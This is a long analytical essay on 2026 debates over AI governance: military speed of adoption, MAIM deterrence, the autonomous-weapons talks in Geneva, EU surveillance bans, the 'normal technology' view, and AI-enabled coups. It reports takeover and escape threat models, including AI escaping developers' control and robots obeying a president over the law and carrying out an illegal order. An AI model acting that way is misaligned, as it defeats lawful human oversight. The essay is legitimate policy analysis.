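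The reasoning still deserves an answer, because public debate may undercount the harm of rejecting a tool. If software leads officers to stop the wrong person, that person can complain, but nobody can identify the victim of a crime that a rejected tool would have prevented. Without the face-matching cameras, some of the people arrested at Notting Hill would probably have walked past the police.

The argument for adopting AI quickly in policing, unlike the military argument, doesn't depend on a race. A police force that spends another six months on testing loses whatever the tool would have achieved in that time, and it can estimate that loss by running a trial. It would need to estimate how many suspects officers would have caught without the tool, and how many crimes the force would have solved by spending the same money on detectives.

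### How a lead could become decisive

Much of the urgency comes from the idea that a small lead in AI could turn into permanent military superiority. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) explains how this could happen. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. They use "superintelligence" to mean AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. This is much narrower than the US government's use of "super intelligence", which is now its name for AI in general, according to Terrill (2026) in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*.

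1. A developer builds an AI that does AI research as well as the best humans, at about 100 times their speed.
2. It runs 10,000 copies, which design the next generation of AI without human help.
3. Even if this speeds up progress only tenfold overall, a decade of progress takes a year.
4. The resulting AI invents weapons that rivals can't match.

If one country started this process six months before its rival, it would make as much progress in those six months as used to take about five years. Michael estimated that China was six months to a year behind.

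Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish two levels of superiority. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could defeat its rivals, for example by wrecking their infrastructure with a cyberweapon, but the rivals could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A country with a "strategic monopoly" could also prevent nuclear retaliation, perhaps by tracking every hidden submarine or shooting down every missile.

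The last step, turning designs into working hardware, is the weakest, because factories and field trials may not speed up tenfold. A missile shield would also face Parnas's old objection that nobody can test one against a real attack.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't want the United States to seek a monopoly on superintelligence. A congressional commission had suggested a Manhattan Project to build it, but the three think China would have good reason to attack such a project. If the project succeeded, China would be at America's mercy, and if the Americans lost control of their AI, everyone would be in danger.

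They expect states to deter such projects by threatening to sabotage them, and call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side dares to strike first. A state would start by spying on a rival's developers. It could then secretly corrupt a training run or make chips fail more often. Next, it would move to open cyberattacks on data centres and their power plants, then physical attacks on them, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. If both sides know this, neither should try for a monopoly.

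Each side would keep the stand-off stable by making clear how it might escalate, building large data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections so that rivals don't mistake an ordinary chatbot service for a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues still want states to compete in ways that fall short of such a bid, by adopting AI-enabled weapons and making their own chips. They therefore favour adopting AI quickly in most areas but oppose racing for superintelligence.

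A nuclear launch is hard to mistake for anything else, but under MAIM a government has to notice a software project in time and guess what it is for. If it guesses wrong, it may start the war it was trying to prevent. The threat of sabotage also gives a country a reason to hide its project. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that hiding one is very hard, since building a large data centre underground could cost hundreds of billions of dollars and take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and spies could still get in.

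### Every side can reason this way

The main objection is that the argument from rivalry gives every country the same reason to speed up. David Petraeus, a former CIA director, told an audience in Delhi that every country needs to accelerate, according to NDTV Profit's *Nobel Laureate-Level AI Model By December?* (2026). If every country takes his advice, none gains much on the others, and all have less time for testing.

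Suppose the United States and a rival each choose between testing new weapons fully and rushing them. The scores below are invented, and higher is better for the United States. The rival has the same scores in reverse. The scores leave out any harm that rushed weapons do to the side that uses them.

| | Rival tests fully | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| US tests fully | 3 | 1 |
| US rushes | 4 | 2 |

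Whatever the rival does, the United States gains a point by rushing. The rival reasons the same way, so both rush and each scores 2, though each would have scored 3 if neither had rushed.

Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials who dread losing might accept a chance of 10% or more that their own AI escapes control, an attitude they compare to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

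They reply that it would be better if both sides held back, but that neither can bring this about just by asking. Armed forces want the abilities that a pause would forbid, and each side would suspect the other of cheating on a treaty that nobody could verify. That is why they rely on threats and inspections. Hegseth's strategy contains a different reply, that fast adoption also means fast correction, with feedback from users within days. Fast correction should work for a clumsy planning tool, but it can't undo a strike on the wrong building. Michael adds that the military needs "appropriate human judgment at every level", though Petraeus thinks people are already moving from making each decision themselves to supervising the machines that decide.

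None of these replies deals with the harm that rushed weapons do to their own side. In the table, rushing is no longer the better choice once that harm exceeds one point. An army that can't trust its weapons has a selfish reason to test them, whatever its rival does.

### What would show that speed costs more than it gains

The Pentagon could measure some of the effects of adopting AI quickly. Officials could record each test that the Barrier Removal Board waives and later compare the failure rate of the untested systems with that of similar systems that went through the test. If the untested systems failed much more often, in ways the test would have caught, the waiver was not worth the time it saved. The department could also give a new model to some units after 30 days and to others after four months of extra testing, then compare their errors and results. This would be easy to try on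 office work, since up to two million people a week use the department's AI platform, GenAI.mil.

In combat, the useful figures would be civilian and friendly deaths per strike at different speeds of operation, but these are much harder to get. In February 2026, a US strike in Iran hit a girls' school and killed more than 100 people, after planning that involved an AI targeting system. The military hasn't released its findings, so outsiders can't tell whether haste contributed.

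A fair comparison would also include the harm caused by waiting, such as the deaths of soldiers in a drone attack while a working defence awaits certification, and the way rivals respond. If China cut its testing because the United States had done so, the American gain would shrink and the danger to both countries would grow.

Rare disasters are the hardest part to measure. If rushed military AI brought a 2% chance of accidental war each year, the strategy would still have about a 90% chance of going five years without one and looking like a success.

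## The view that some uses should be ruled out in advance

Supporters of fast adoption weigh the benefits of a use of AI against its possible harms. Others want red lines, meaning a few uses that a law or a developer rules out whatever the benefit.

Some people who hold this view think certain uses are wrong in themselves. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), objects to letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions. She calls this "a moral red line" and says better technology can't fix the problem, according to APR's *Killer robots* (2026). Others worry more about timing. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International calls for new law "before these systems become entrenched in military practice".

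Horn applies Collingridge's worry about dependence to weapons. An army that plans its battles around autonomous drones would lose a great deal from a ban, so its government will probably oppose one. A government that hasn't bought such drones would lose much less.

Hinds's reason would hold even if the weapons never made a mistake. Horn's depends on how much harder a ban becomes with time, and the historical evidence on that is mixed. In 1995 governments banned blinding laser weapons before they were widely used. But in 1997 many governments banned antipersonnel landmines after armies had relied on them for decades.

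### What treaty campaigners would ban

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty restricting weapons that injure people excessively or can't distinguish soldiers from civilians. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft by the convention's expert group, counts a weapon as autonomous if it selects and attacks targets by itself, even if a person set the type of target beforehand or the weapon destroys only objects. Governments changed the draft before adopting a final version in September 2026.

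Campaigners want to ban only some of the weapons in that definition. In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects nobody can predict, and limiting the rest to "military objectives by nature". In the law of war, this phrase covers things like tanks and warships, which are military however they are used. A house or a pickup truck becomes a lawful target only because of how people use it. Under the ICRC's rule, an autonomous weapon could attack tanks but not a vehicle like the one at Barisha.

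The campaigners are mainly trying to stop the next generation of weapons. Neither rule would affect Maven, because a person approves each target, and neither would affect most of the drones that kill civilians now. In Sudan, drone strikes caused more than 80% of the 1,390 civilian casualties in the first half of 2026, according to a UN report cited in Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). Some of those drones were semi-autonomous, but people still controlled them, if only remotely.

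### The decision in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works by consensus, so a few governments can block what most others want. In 2021 Russia, the United States, India and Israel did most of the blocking, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). By then, 40 countries had called for new law. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted 130 that supported a binding agreement (*Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, 2026).

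In early September 2026 the expert group agreed on a text that could become the basis of a treaty. It defines the weapons, requires human judgement and control, and covers reducing risks and assigning responsibility. But Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and some others insisted on weakening it. The final version does not mention ethics, design and development, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Traceability may be the most serious loss, because without good records nobody can show afterwards whether a person or a program chose the target.

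A week later, Russia's delegate explained his country's position at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said that existing law covers these weapons, that the weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Austria's delegate complained that a few countries had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, but the delegate still wanted to negotiate a treaty from what was left.

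At the full conference in Geneva in November, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The United States proposed five years of discussions on optional guidelines. Delegates announced a compromise early on 21 November. Government experts now have two years to draft an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have, with a binding protocol as one option, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

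Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one, which 163 states had called for at the UN a month earlier. Governments have agreed to write rules but have not agreed whether those rules will be binding, and the countries that resisted binding rules this year can resist them again in 2028. If Horn is right about entrenchment, the delay makes their resistance more likely, since more armies will have these weapons by then.

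Supporters of a treaty could also use Article 8 of the convention, which lets any member propose a negotiating conference in writing. The UN must convene it if a majority of members, meaning at least 65, agree. By September, 70 members had said they were ready to negotiate, which would be enough if they all agreed to a conference. But members that support negotiations in principle may be reluctant to hold them against the wishes of Russia and the United States.

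### Europe's bans on police surveillance

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025. Two of the bans affect ordinary police work.

One ban covers predicting whether a person will commit a crime solely from their profile or an assessment of their personality. It would be illegal, for example, to use a program that rated a man as a likely burglar because of his age, neighbourhood and debts. Police may still use software to support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. The meaning of "solely" is open to legal dispute. Forecasts of which streets will have burglaries mostly fall outside the ban.

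The other is on live face recognition by police in public places. The Act allows it only where strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- finding missing people, or particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in certain serious crimes, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

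A country must also pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions. A court or an independent authority has to approve each use. In an emergency the police can start without approval, but they must apply for it within 24 hours, and if the answer is no they must stop and delete the data.

The Act would be very restrictive for London's police, but it does not bind them because Britain is outside the EU. It allows live face recognition only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person, so a general watchlist like the one at Notting Hill, which had more than 18,000 entries, seems unlikely to qualify. In practice, the European ban works more like a strict warrant system, which prevents routine scanning but keeps the technology available for emergencies. The rules for searching recorded footage for a face are looser.

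The Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Police who flew a drone over a demonstration to recognise faces would need to fit one of the exceptions, but an army using the same drone purely for defence would not. The Act also does nothing to limit autonomous weapons in war.

### A rule for democracies

In January 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published his own proposal in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He is mostly concerned with AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can run as millions of copies. He lists four ways a government could use such AI to take or keep power.

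Swarms of armed drones could defeat any army and follow every citizen. Surveillance software could read the world's electronic messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government. An AI agent could spread propaganda by talking with someone for years and gradually shaping their opinions. An AI adviser, which Amodei calls a "virtual Bismarck", could work out a strategy for using the other three.

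Dictators currently need many people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Amodei fears that AI will remove this limit on power, in democracies as well as dictatorships, because the tools need so few people to run them. But he thinks democracies need AI to defend themselves against autocracies, especially China. He says they should use it for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

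Amodei considers domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda "entirely illegitimate". He finds autonomous weapons and strategic advice from AI harder to judge, because a democracy might need both in a war. He urges great caution with these, and perhaps oversight from outside the executive branch, so that a handful of people can't run a drone army by themselves. The ICRC would ban every country from using a drone that hunts enemy soldiers on its own, whereas Amodei might let a democracy under attack use one with safeguards.

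His best argument for acting early concerns a gap in American law. He thinks the government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution. Until now that hardly mattered, since nobody could have listened to all the recordings. But AI could transcribe them and work out the loyalties of most citizens. He would support new legislation to stop this, or even a constitutional amendment.

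The general rule is much less useful than the specific bans. A leader who wants to track his opponents will call them a security threat, and few elected governments will admit to resembling an autocracy. Calling only *domestic* mass surveillance a red line also leaves open what a democracy may do to people abroad. Amodei also has a commercial interest, since Anthropic supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies, though it has refused the Pentagon some uses of its models.

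### One drone under three rules

Instead of banning a use, a law could require human control or only require the user to disclose what the system does. In his essay, Amodei prefers to start with disclosure for some other dangers, such as AI systems that escape their developers' control, and to add stricter rules as the evidence improves.

Many drones in Ukraine have software that takes over for the last 500 metres of an attack, according to Mother Jones. Suppose an operator sees a pickup truck on a screen, decides it is carrying soldiers and selects it. The software then steers the drone into it. At 100 kilometres an hour, the last 500 metres take 18 seconds. Now suppose an update lets the drone fly to an area and choose a truck by itself.

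| Rule | The operator chose the truck | The drone chooses a truck |
|---|---|---|
| The ICRC's proposed ban | Allowed, because a person selected the target | Banned, because a pickup truck isn't military by nature |
| Duty of human control | Allowed if the operator could judge the target properly | Allowed only if a person limits the area, time and type of target tightly enough to foresee the result |
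| Duty of disclosure | Allowed if the army reports how the drone works and what it hits | Allowed on the same condition |

A strict duty of human control might also require the operator to be able to call off the attack during those 18 seconds. That would be a serious military disadvantage, because the operator can't call off the attack if the enemy jams the radio link, and jamming is a reason to have software that can finish the attack alone. Armies would therefore prefer a duty that they can meet before launch.

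Disclosure burdens an army the least, but it wouldn't prevent any strikes. It could reveal that the software mistakes ambulances for trucks, as long as the army has to report its errors to someone who can act on them.

### Cheating, definitions and countries that won't sign

A drone that waits for an operator's order and one that chooses its own targets may differ only in their software. An inspector can count missile silos, but an army could show the inspector a drone that needs an operator and install the autonomous software that night. This is a strong objection to banning the ability to attack autonomously. It is a weaker objection to banning certain attacks, because the laws of war already forbid many things that nobody can check beforehand. Investigators establish afterwards whether soldiers shot prisoners. They could do something similar with a drone strike if the army had kept records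 of what the operator saw and ordered, so it matters that the negotiators dropped traceability.

Defining autonomous weapons is a separate problem. Many warships have guns that shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a crew would react too slowly. Under the December draft, such a gun would probably count as an autonomous weapon. Under the ICRC's proposal, it would stay legal because missiles are military by nature. Tanks are a harder case, because a weapon that attacks a tank usually kills the people inside. The ICRC presumably means to ban weapons that search for people, not tanks, but a treaty would need to make that explicit, or each army would interpret it to suit itself.

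The third difficulty is that the countries most likely to build these weapons may refuse to sign. Stop Killer Robots answers that willing countries should go ahead anyway. Supporters of the landmine and cluster munition bans did this when they negotiated their treaties outside the CCW, without the major military powers. Supporters of this approach hope that a treaty will make a weapon disreputable and shrink the market for it, even in countries the treaty doesn't bind.

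But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty because they feared Russia, which had never joined. Autonomous drones may be even harder to control than landmines. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, told APR that individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or even build some autonomous weapons. She gives this as a reason to hurry, but it also means that a treaty between governments would address only part of the danger.

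Bans on surveillance at home largely avoid these problems. If French police stop scanning crowds, France doesn't become easier to invade, so it doesn't need to wait for Russia or China to do the same. Its courts and regulators can also demand records from its own police, while no foreign inspector can demand them from an army. The case for ruling out uses in advance is therefore stronger for domestic surveillance than for weapons, even though most international diplomacy on these uses has been about weapons.

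### What the United States and China said

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, while delegates at the Geneva conference were still arguing. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC what they had agreed. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he described both a broad promise, that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and a narrower one, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".

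The broad promise would rule out a drone that chooses which truck to attack, at least without some human involvement. The narrow promise probably wouldn't, because few people would call an attack on one truck a major military action.

Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that Trump said he and Xi had agreed to "joint guardrails". Global Times, a Chinese state-owned newspaper, gave a more general account in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). It reported Xi saying that the two countries should communicate more about AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, but didn't report him mentioning military decisions.

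Neither government put the military agreement in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments haven't explained what counts as a major action, how much a person must do, or how either side would check on the other. A person who presses "approve" hundreds of times a day might satisfy Bessent's wording. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

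The two countries have agreed on a limit before. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments recorded this in their official accounts, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024). The agreement is narrow, and neither side gave up anything it was known to want.

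In September 2026 the United States and China also announced a channel for discussing AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Such a channel doesn't rule out any use of AI, but it could still be useful. If an autonomous drone sank a patrol boat in the Taiwan Strait, one government could ask the other whether anyone had ordered the attack.

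## The view that institutions will learn from mistakes

Some people expect governments and companies to make many mistakes with AI and then correct them, as they did with cars and factory machinery. Courts award damages, regulators withdraw licences, insurers charge careless firms more, and professions discipline members who break their rules. Supporters of red lines instead want the law to prevent certain mistakes.

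*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is the best-known statement of this view. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, wrote it for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and expect it to transform work over several decades.

People who hold this view accept that people will make serious errors with AI, including some nobody foresaw. But they do not think this means society will mishandle it, because they expect the riskiest uses to spread slowly enough for institutions to notice the errors and respond.

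### Invention, product and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into stages that move at different speeds. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model, and innovation turns the method into a product. Adoption is a person or organisation deciding to use the product, and diffusion is the spread of that use through the economy. A laboratory might invent a better way to compare faces, and a company might build it into a camera system within months. A police force that buys the system still has to train officers, write rules and learn in which situations the software fails.

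Electricity spread slowly for this reason. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained much from it only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Software can reach millions of people overnight, but they may not use it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) point out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users tried them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor worry less than many researchers about how fast laboratories improve their models, because AI does most of its good and harm when people use it.

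### Why costly errors slow adoption

AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. It could make millions of bad moves because a lost game hurts nobody. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but a mistake can kill someone, so developers had to expand their road tests gradually, over more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever errors have serious consequences and developers can't easily simulate the task.

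They also cite medicine. Most American doctors now use AI, according to a survey by the American Medical Association, but that includes software that types up dictated notes. In 2024 only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Doctors who let a chatbot make their decisions would risk malpractice suits and breach professional codes. These figures are old for a field that changes as quickly as AI, but the legal risks remain.

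In both examples, errors hurt the people who choose the technology. A carmaker loses its licence and a doctor gets sued. But if rent-setting software like RealPage's recommends too high a rent, the tenant pays and the landlord may profit, so fear of error gives landlords little reason to avoid it. The claim about slow adoption is more convincing when it is limited to errors that harm the people who adopt the technology.

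### How regulators change the incentives

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that companies often leave other people to bear the harm from poor safety. American meatpackers, mine owners and steamboat companies did this in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Customers and workers couldn't easily judge the danger, so firms gained little by being careful. Governments responded with inspections, labels and legal liability, which made carelessness expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor think regulators can deal with AI races in the same way, one industry at a time.

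Narayanan and Kapoor see this happening with self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as cautious, leads the industry on safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively and lost its licence. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit after its fatal crash. They believe poor safety helped to cause these failures. That is plausible, but the sample is small, and they admit they don't yet know what consequences Tesla will face for its own aggressive approach.

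Institutions handled social media much worse. When a car crashes, investigators can usually find out why, but researchers still argue about how much harm recommendation algorithms do. In the Persuasion interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said research and policy took well over a decade to catch up with social media's effects. Institutions therefore seem to learn fastest when someone can trace a harm to its cause. A wrongful arrest is fairly easy to trace, but a tenant can't tell how much of a rent increase came from an algorithm.

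Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that rivalry between countries will force governments to neglect safety, because a country that uses unsafe AI mostly hurts itself. Although countries raced to build nuclear weapons, they didn't race to build unsafe nuclear power stations, and accidents turned many voters against nuclear power. In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor saw no rush to adopt AI carelessly, but nine months later Hegseth told the Pentagon to adopt it faster. That doesn't strictly contradict them, because they had excluded military AI from their analysis, saying it involved secret capabilities and needed separate study.

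### Resilience instead of restriction

Many AI safety proposals would limit who can have powerful models. A government might license developers, restrict chip exports or ban open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor call this nonproliferation, a term from nuclear arms control. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from an attack or accident and recover from it.

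A criminal planning a phishing attack can ask a model to write a friendly email to a company's employee, then use the email to steal a password. A salesman could make the same request, so a model that refused all such requests would be useless to honest people who need these emails. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training help protect against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the email.

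The journalist Derek Thompson disagreed in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He thinks AI may develop dangerous abilities that even its makers don't expect, and that governments may therefore need to keep some products off the market. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that month in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Nuclear controls work to some extent, they argue, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and they say the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to impose more and more restrictions, perhaps including limits on what researchers may publish.

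They also recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who released some. Courts and officials later relaxed the rules, and encryption now protects online banking. But they acknowledge that Americans accepted wider FBI surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite, so societies don't always reject such powers.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting access might help in the short run. Even a few months' delay can be valuable if defenders use it to repair hospital computers or power grids. Resilience also has limits, because some harms, such as a mistaken air strike, can't be reversed the way a bank can refund stolen money. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that spreading powerful models widely could make a future superintelligence harder to control, and they recommend doing it cautiously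 and being ready to change course.

### What they say about concentrated power

Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, mass surveillance, authoritarian government and concentrated power are much more important dangers than a machine that escapes control. People cause these harms by using working software to advance their own interests.

Another reason they oppose nonproliferation is that licensing only a handful of developers would give those companies even more power, and a flaw in one popular model could affect every product that relied on it. They want more competition, open models and several regulators instead of one. They admit that their usual remedy, letting careless firms fail, offers little comfort if a company is so large that its failure would do widespread damage.

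Narayanan and Kapoor's case that institutions will learn from mistakes is weaker for government surveillance than for accidents. A court can correct a carmaker because the carmaker doesn't control the court, but a government that uses AI to watch judges and journalists could weaken the people who would otherwise correct it. They propose strengthening democracy and the free press in advance, which is sensible but assumes that those in power will allow it.

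### Why war may be different

Scott Sullivan (2026), a law professor at the US military academy at West Point, argues in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* that armed forces lack much of the feedback that corrects civilian technology. A hospital that adopts an untested tool risks a lawsuit, while under Hegseth's strategy a military exercise that uses too little AI risks losing resources.

The people who choose military software also rarely suffer from its errors. Brave1, a programme backed by the Ukrainian government, lets foreign companies test weapons at the front and get expert feedback almost at once. The manufacturers learn quickly, but Ukrainian soldiers and civilians suffer when the weapons fail. Feedback on whether a drone hit its target also doesn't show whether it was the right target.

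The harm may not count as a violation of the law of war either. Commanders have to weigh expected civilian deaths against military advantage in each individual strike, so if software finds many more lawful targets, an army can kill many more civilians without breaking the rule. According to Sullivan, AI tools raised the number of targets Israeli forces identified in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day.

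Secrecy makes these mistakes harder to correct. A judge notices when a chatbot invents a legal case, but a government can classify the records of a bad strike, and American officials can invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence from courts. The US military never released its second review of the Barisha attack. In domestic surveillance, someone whom a security agency wrongly puts on a secret watchlist may never find out, unlike someone whom police wrongly arrest.

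The pace of military AI in 2026 also leaves less time to learn. War on the Rocks, a national security website, reports that Project Maven claims to have raised targeting speed to 5,000 targets in a single day, far above the average in the Iran war. At that speed, a 1% error rate would produce 350 wrong targets in a week, perhaps before anyone had begun investigating the first.

Parts of the military still adopt AI slowly. Jake Steckler (2026), a former Army aviation officer, identifies eight bottlenecks in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, using autonomous drones as his case study. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, says in a summary that AI already plays a growing role in intelligence analysis and decision support, and that physical autonomous systems could be harder to introduce. So governments may have much more time to learn about autonomous weapons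 than about software that recommends targets.

### What changed in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor haven't properly answered Sullivan. The list of main essays on their website, *At a glance*, runs to August 2026 and includes studies of law, science and software engineering, but none of warfare.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a fuller answer to some critics who expect AI to start improving itself and far outpace institutions. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that this will happen within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better models can't remove limits outside the laboratory. A new drug still needs trials on patients, and a company still has to reorganise its work.

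Narayanan and Kapoor have become more cautious about this, though. In September 2025 they wrote that their argument held even if AI learned to improve itself. According to his own account in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan told a machine learning conference in July 2026 that the argument held "unless and until" self-improvement or something similar caused a sudden break with the past. He still thought no laboratory breakthrough would suddenly put everyone out of work.

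Software engineering also changed faster than the 2025 essay suggested when it described AI's effect on real programming as apparently modest. By mid-2026, Narayanan was telling Persuasion that AI wrote most code, although companies still employed growing numbers of engineers to decide what to build and to check the results. That supports his point about jobs, but it also shows that adoption can be very quick when errors are easy to find and fix.

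Kapoor and Narayanan concede more in their reply to Thompson. They say that an attacker doesn't need to wait for an organisation to adopt AI, that the transition won't be smooth by default, and that the US government is bad at the ordinary policymaking on which resilience depends. The American research institute RAND (2026) also wants resilience to be the central aim of AI policy, and says the existing wait-and-see approach has failed to provide it.

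In November Kapoor and Narayanan founded a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani. The three announced it in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), where they wrote that institutions are an important source of stability but need "serious reforms". Kapoor and Narayanan had already complained in the original essay that regulation was too slow, so this is partly a change of emphasis. But they now say more clearly that institutions will learn in time only if governments improve them.

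### What the view predicts

Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to take decades, so a few bad years wouldn't refute them. But their reasoning suggests that some things should already be visible. They haven't made predictions about war, so the ones here are an extension of their view.

If institutions learn from their mistakes, we would expect armed forces to try AI on harmless tasks before they trust it with targets. After a mistaken strike, they should find the cause and change the software or the training, and similar mistakes should become rarer. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people who have to approve every machine decision tend to approve them without checking, and they prefer regular audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. If they are right, approving targets one by one will catch fewer errors than its supporters hope.

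On this view, courts and regulators should notice when a faulty policing system leads to wrongful arrests, and police should then raise their standards or drop the system. The view gives much less reason to expect that surveillance will stay limited to its original purpose. Extending an accurate system to new uses isn't a malfunction, and the people in charge may want to do it.

In business, courts should be able to stop abuses such as pricing software that shares rivals' private data, and new competitors should be able to use widely available models to challenge the leaders. Evidence against the view would include companies that stay dominant after regulators act, or customers who want to leave but can't. Narayanan seems to take the second possibility seriously. In July 2026, he and Akash Kapur warned in an essay that AI could lock businesses into their suppliers.

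## The view that concentrated control is the main danger

Narayanan and Kapoor count on courts, regulators and voters to correct people who misuse AI. Other researchers fear that AI could let a small group escape correction altogether. The group might be a president and some advisers, a number of generals or the heads of an AI company. On this view, society can survive many early mistakes as long as someone outside the group can still force the group to stop.

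### Power depends on people who can refuse

The fullest account is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how society might cope with very powerful AI. Like Amodei, the three start from the fact that even a dictator depends on people who can refuse orders, including soldiers, officials and the workers who keep the economy going.

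More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely have them. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson uses a book by Naunihal Singh to explain why. Soldiers don't want to fight their own side, so each tries to back whoever the others will back. Plotters seize the radio station and announce that they have already won. If nobody contradicts them, a tenth of an army can take over a country even if the other soldiers preferred the old government. But in Ghana, a military government later handed power back because so much of society was unhappy with how it ran the country.

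AI that could replace soldiers and officials would remove this check. Davidson and his co-authors have in mind systems far more capable than those of 2025, which would surpass the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design and could control robots. A ruler with enough of these systems wouldn't need to persuade anybody. Going on strike would achieve little, and the ruler could eventually replace even the allies who had helped with the coup.

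Nobody has staged a coup by using AI to replace the people whose cooperation it would otherwise need. There is good historical evidence that rulers depend on people who can refuse to cooperate, but it doesn't show whether AI will be able to replace those people, or how soon.

### AI that is loyal to one leader

A president could openly demand machines that are loyal to him. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the armed forces rush to buy robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. The president says the robots should obey him because he is commander-in-chief. Engineers train them to follow both the law and the president, but nobody settles which comes first. When he later gives an illegal order, some of the robots carry it out.

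American soldiers are strongly committed to the Constitution, and Davidson says Donald Trump met resistance when he wanted military help to deter protests. Davidson thinks a robot army that obeyed only the president would violate the spirit of the Constitution, but he isn't sure it would violate the text, since the framers never imagined such an army.

Davidson thinks a plotter could succeed with only 10% of the robots if the other 90% were built to do nothing during a constitutional crisis. So a cautious-sounding rule that tells machines to stand aside when the law is unclear could help the plotter break the law.

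### Hidden loyalties

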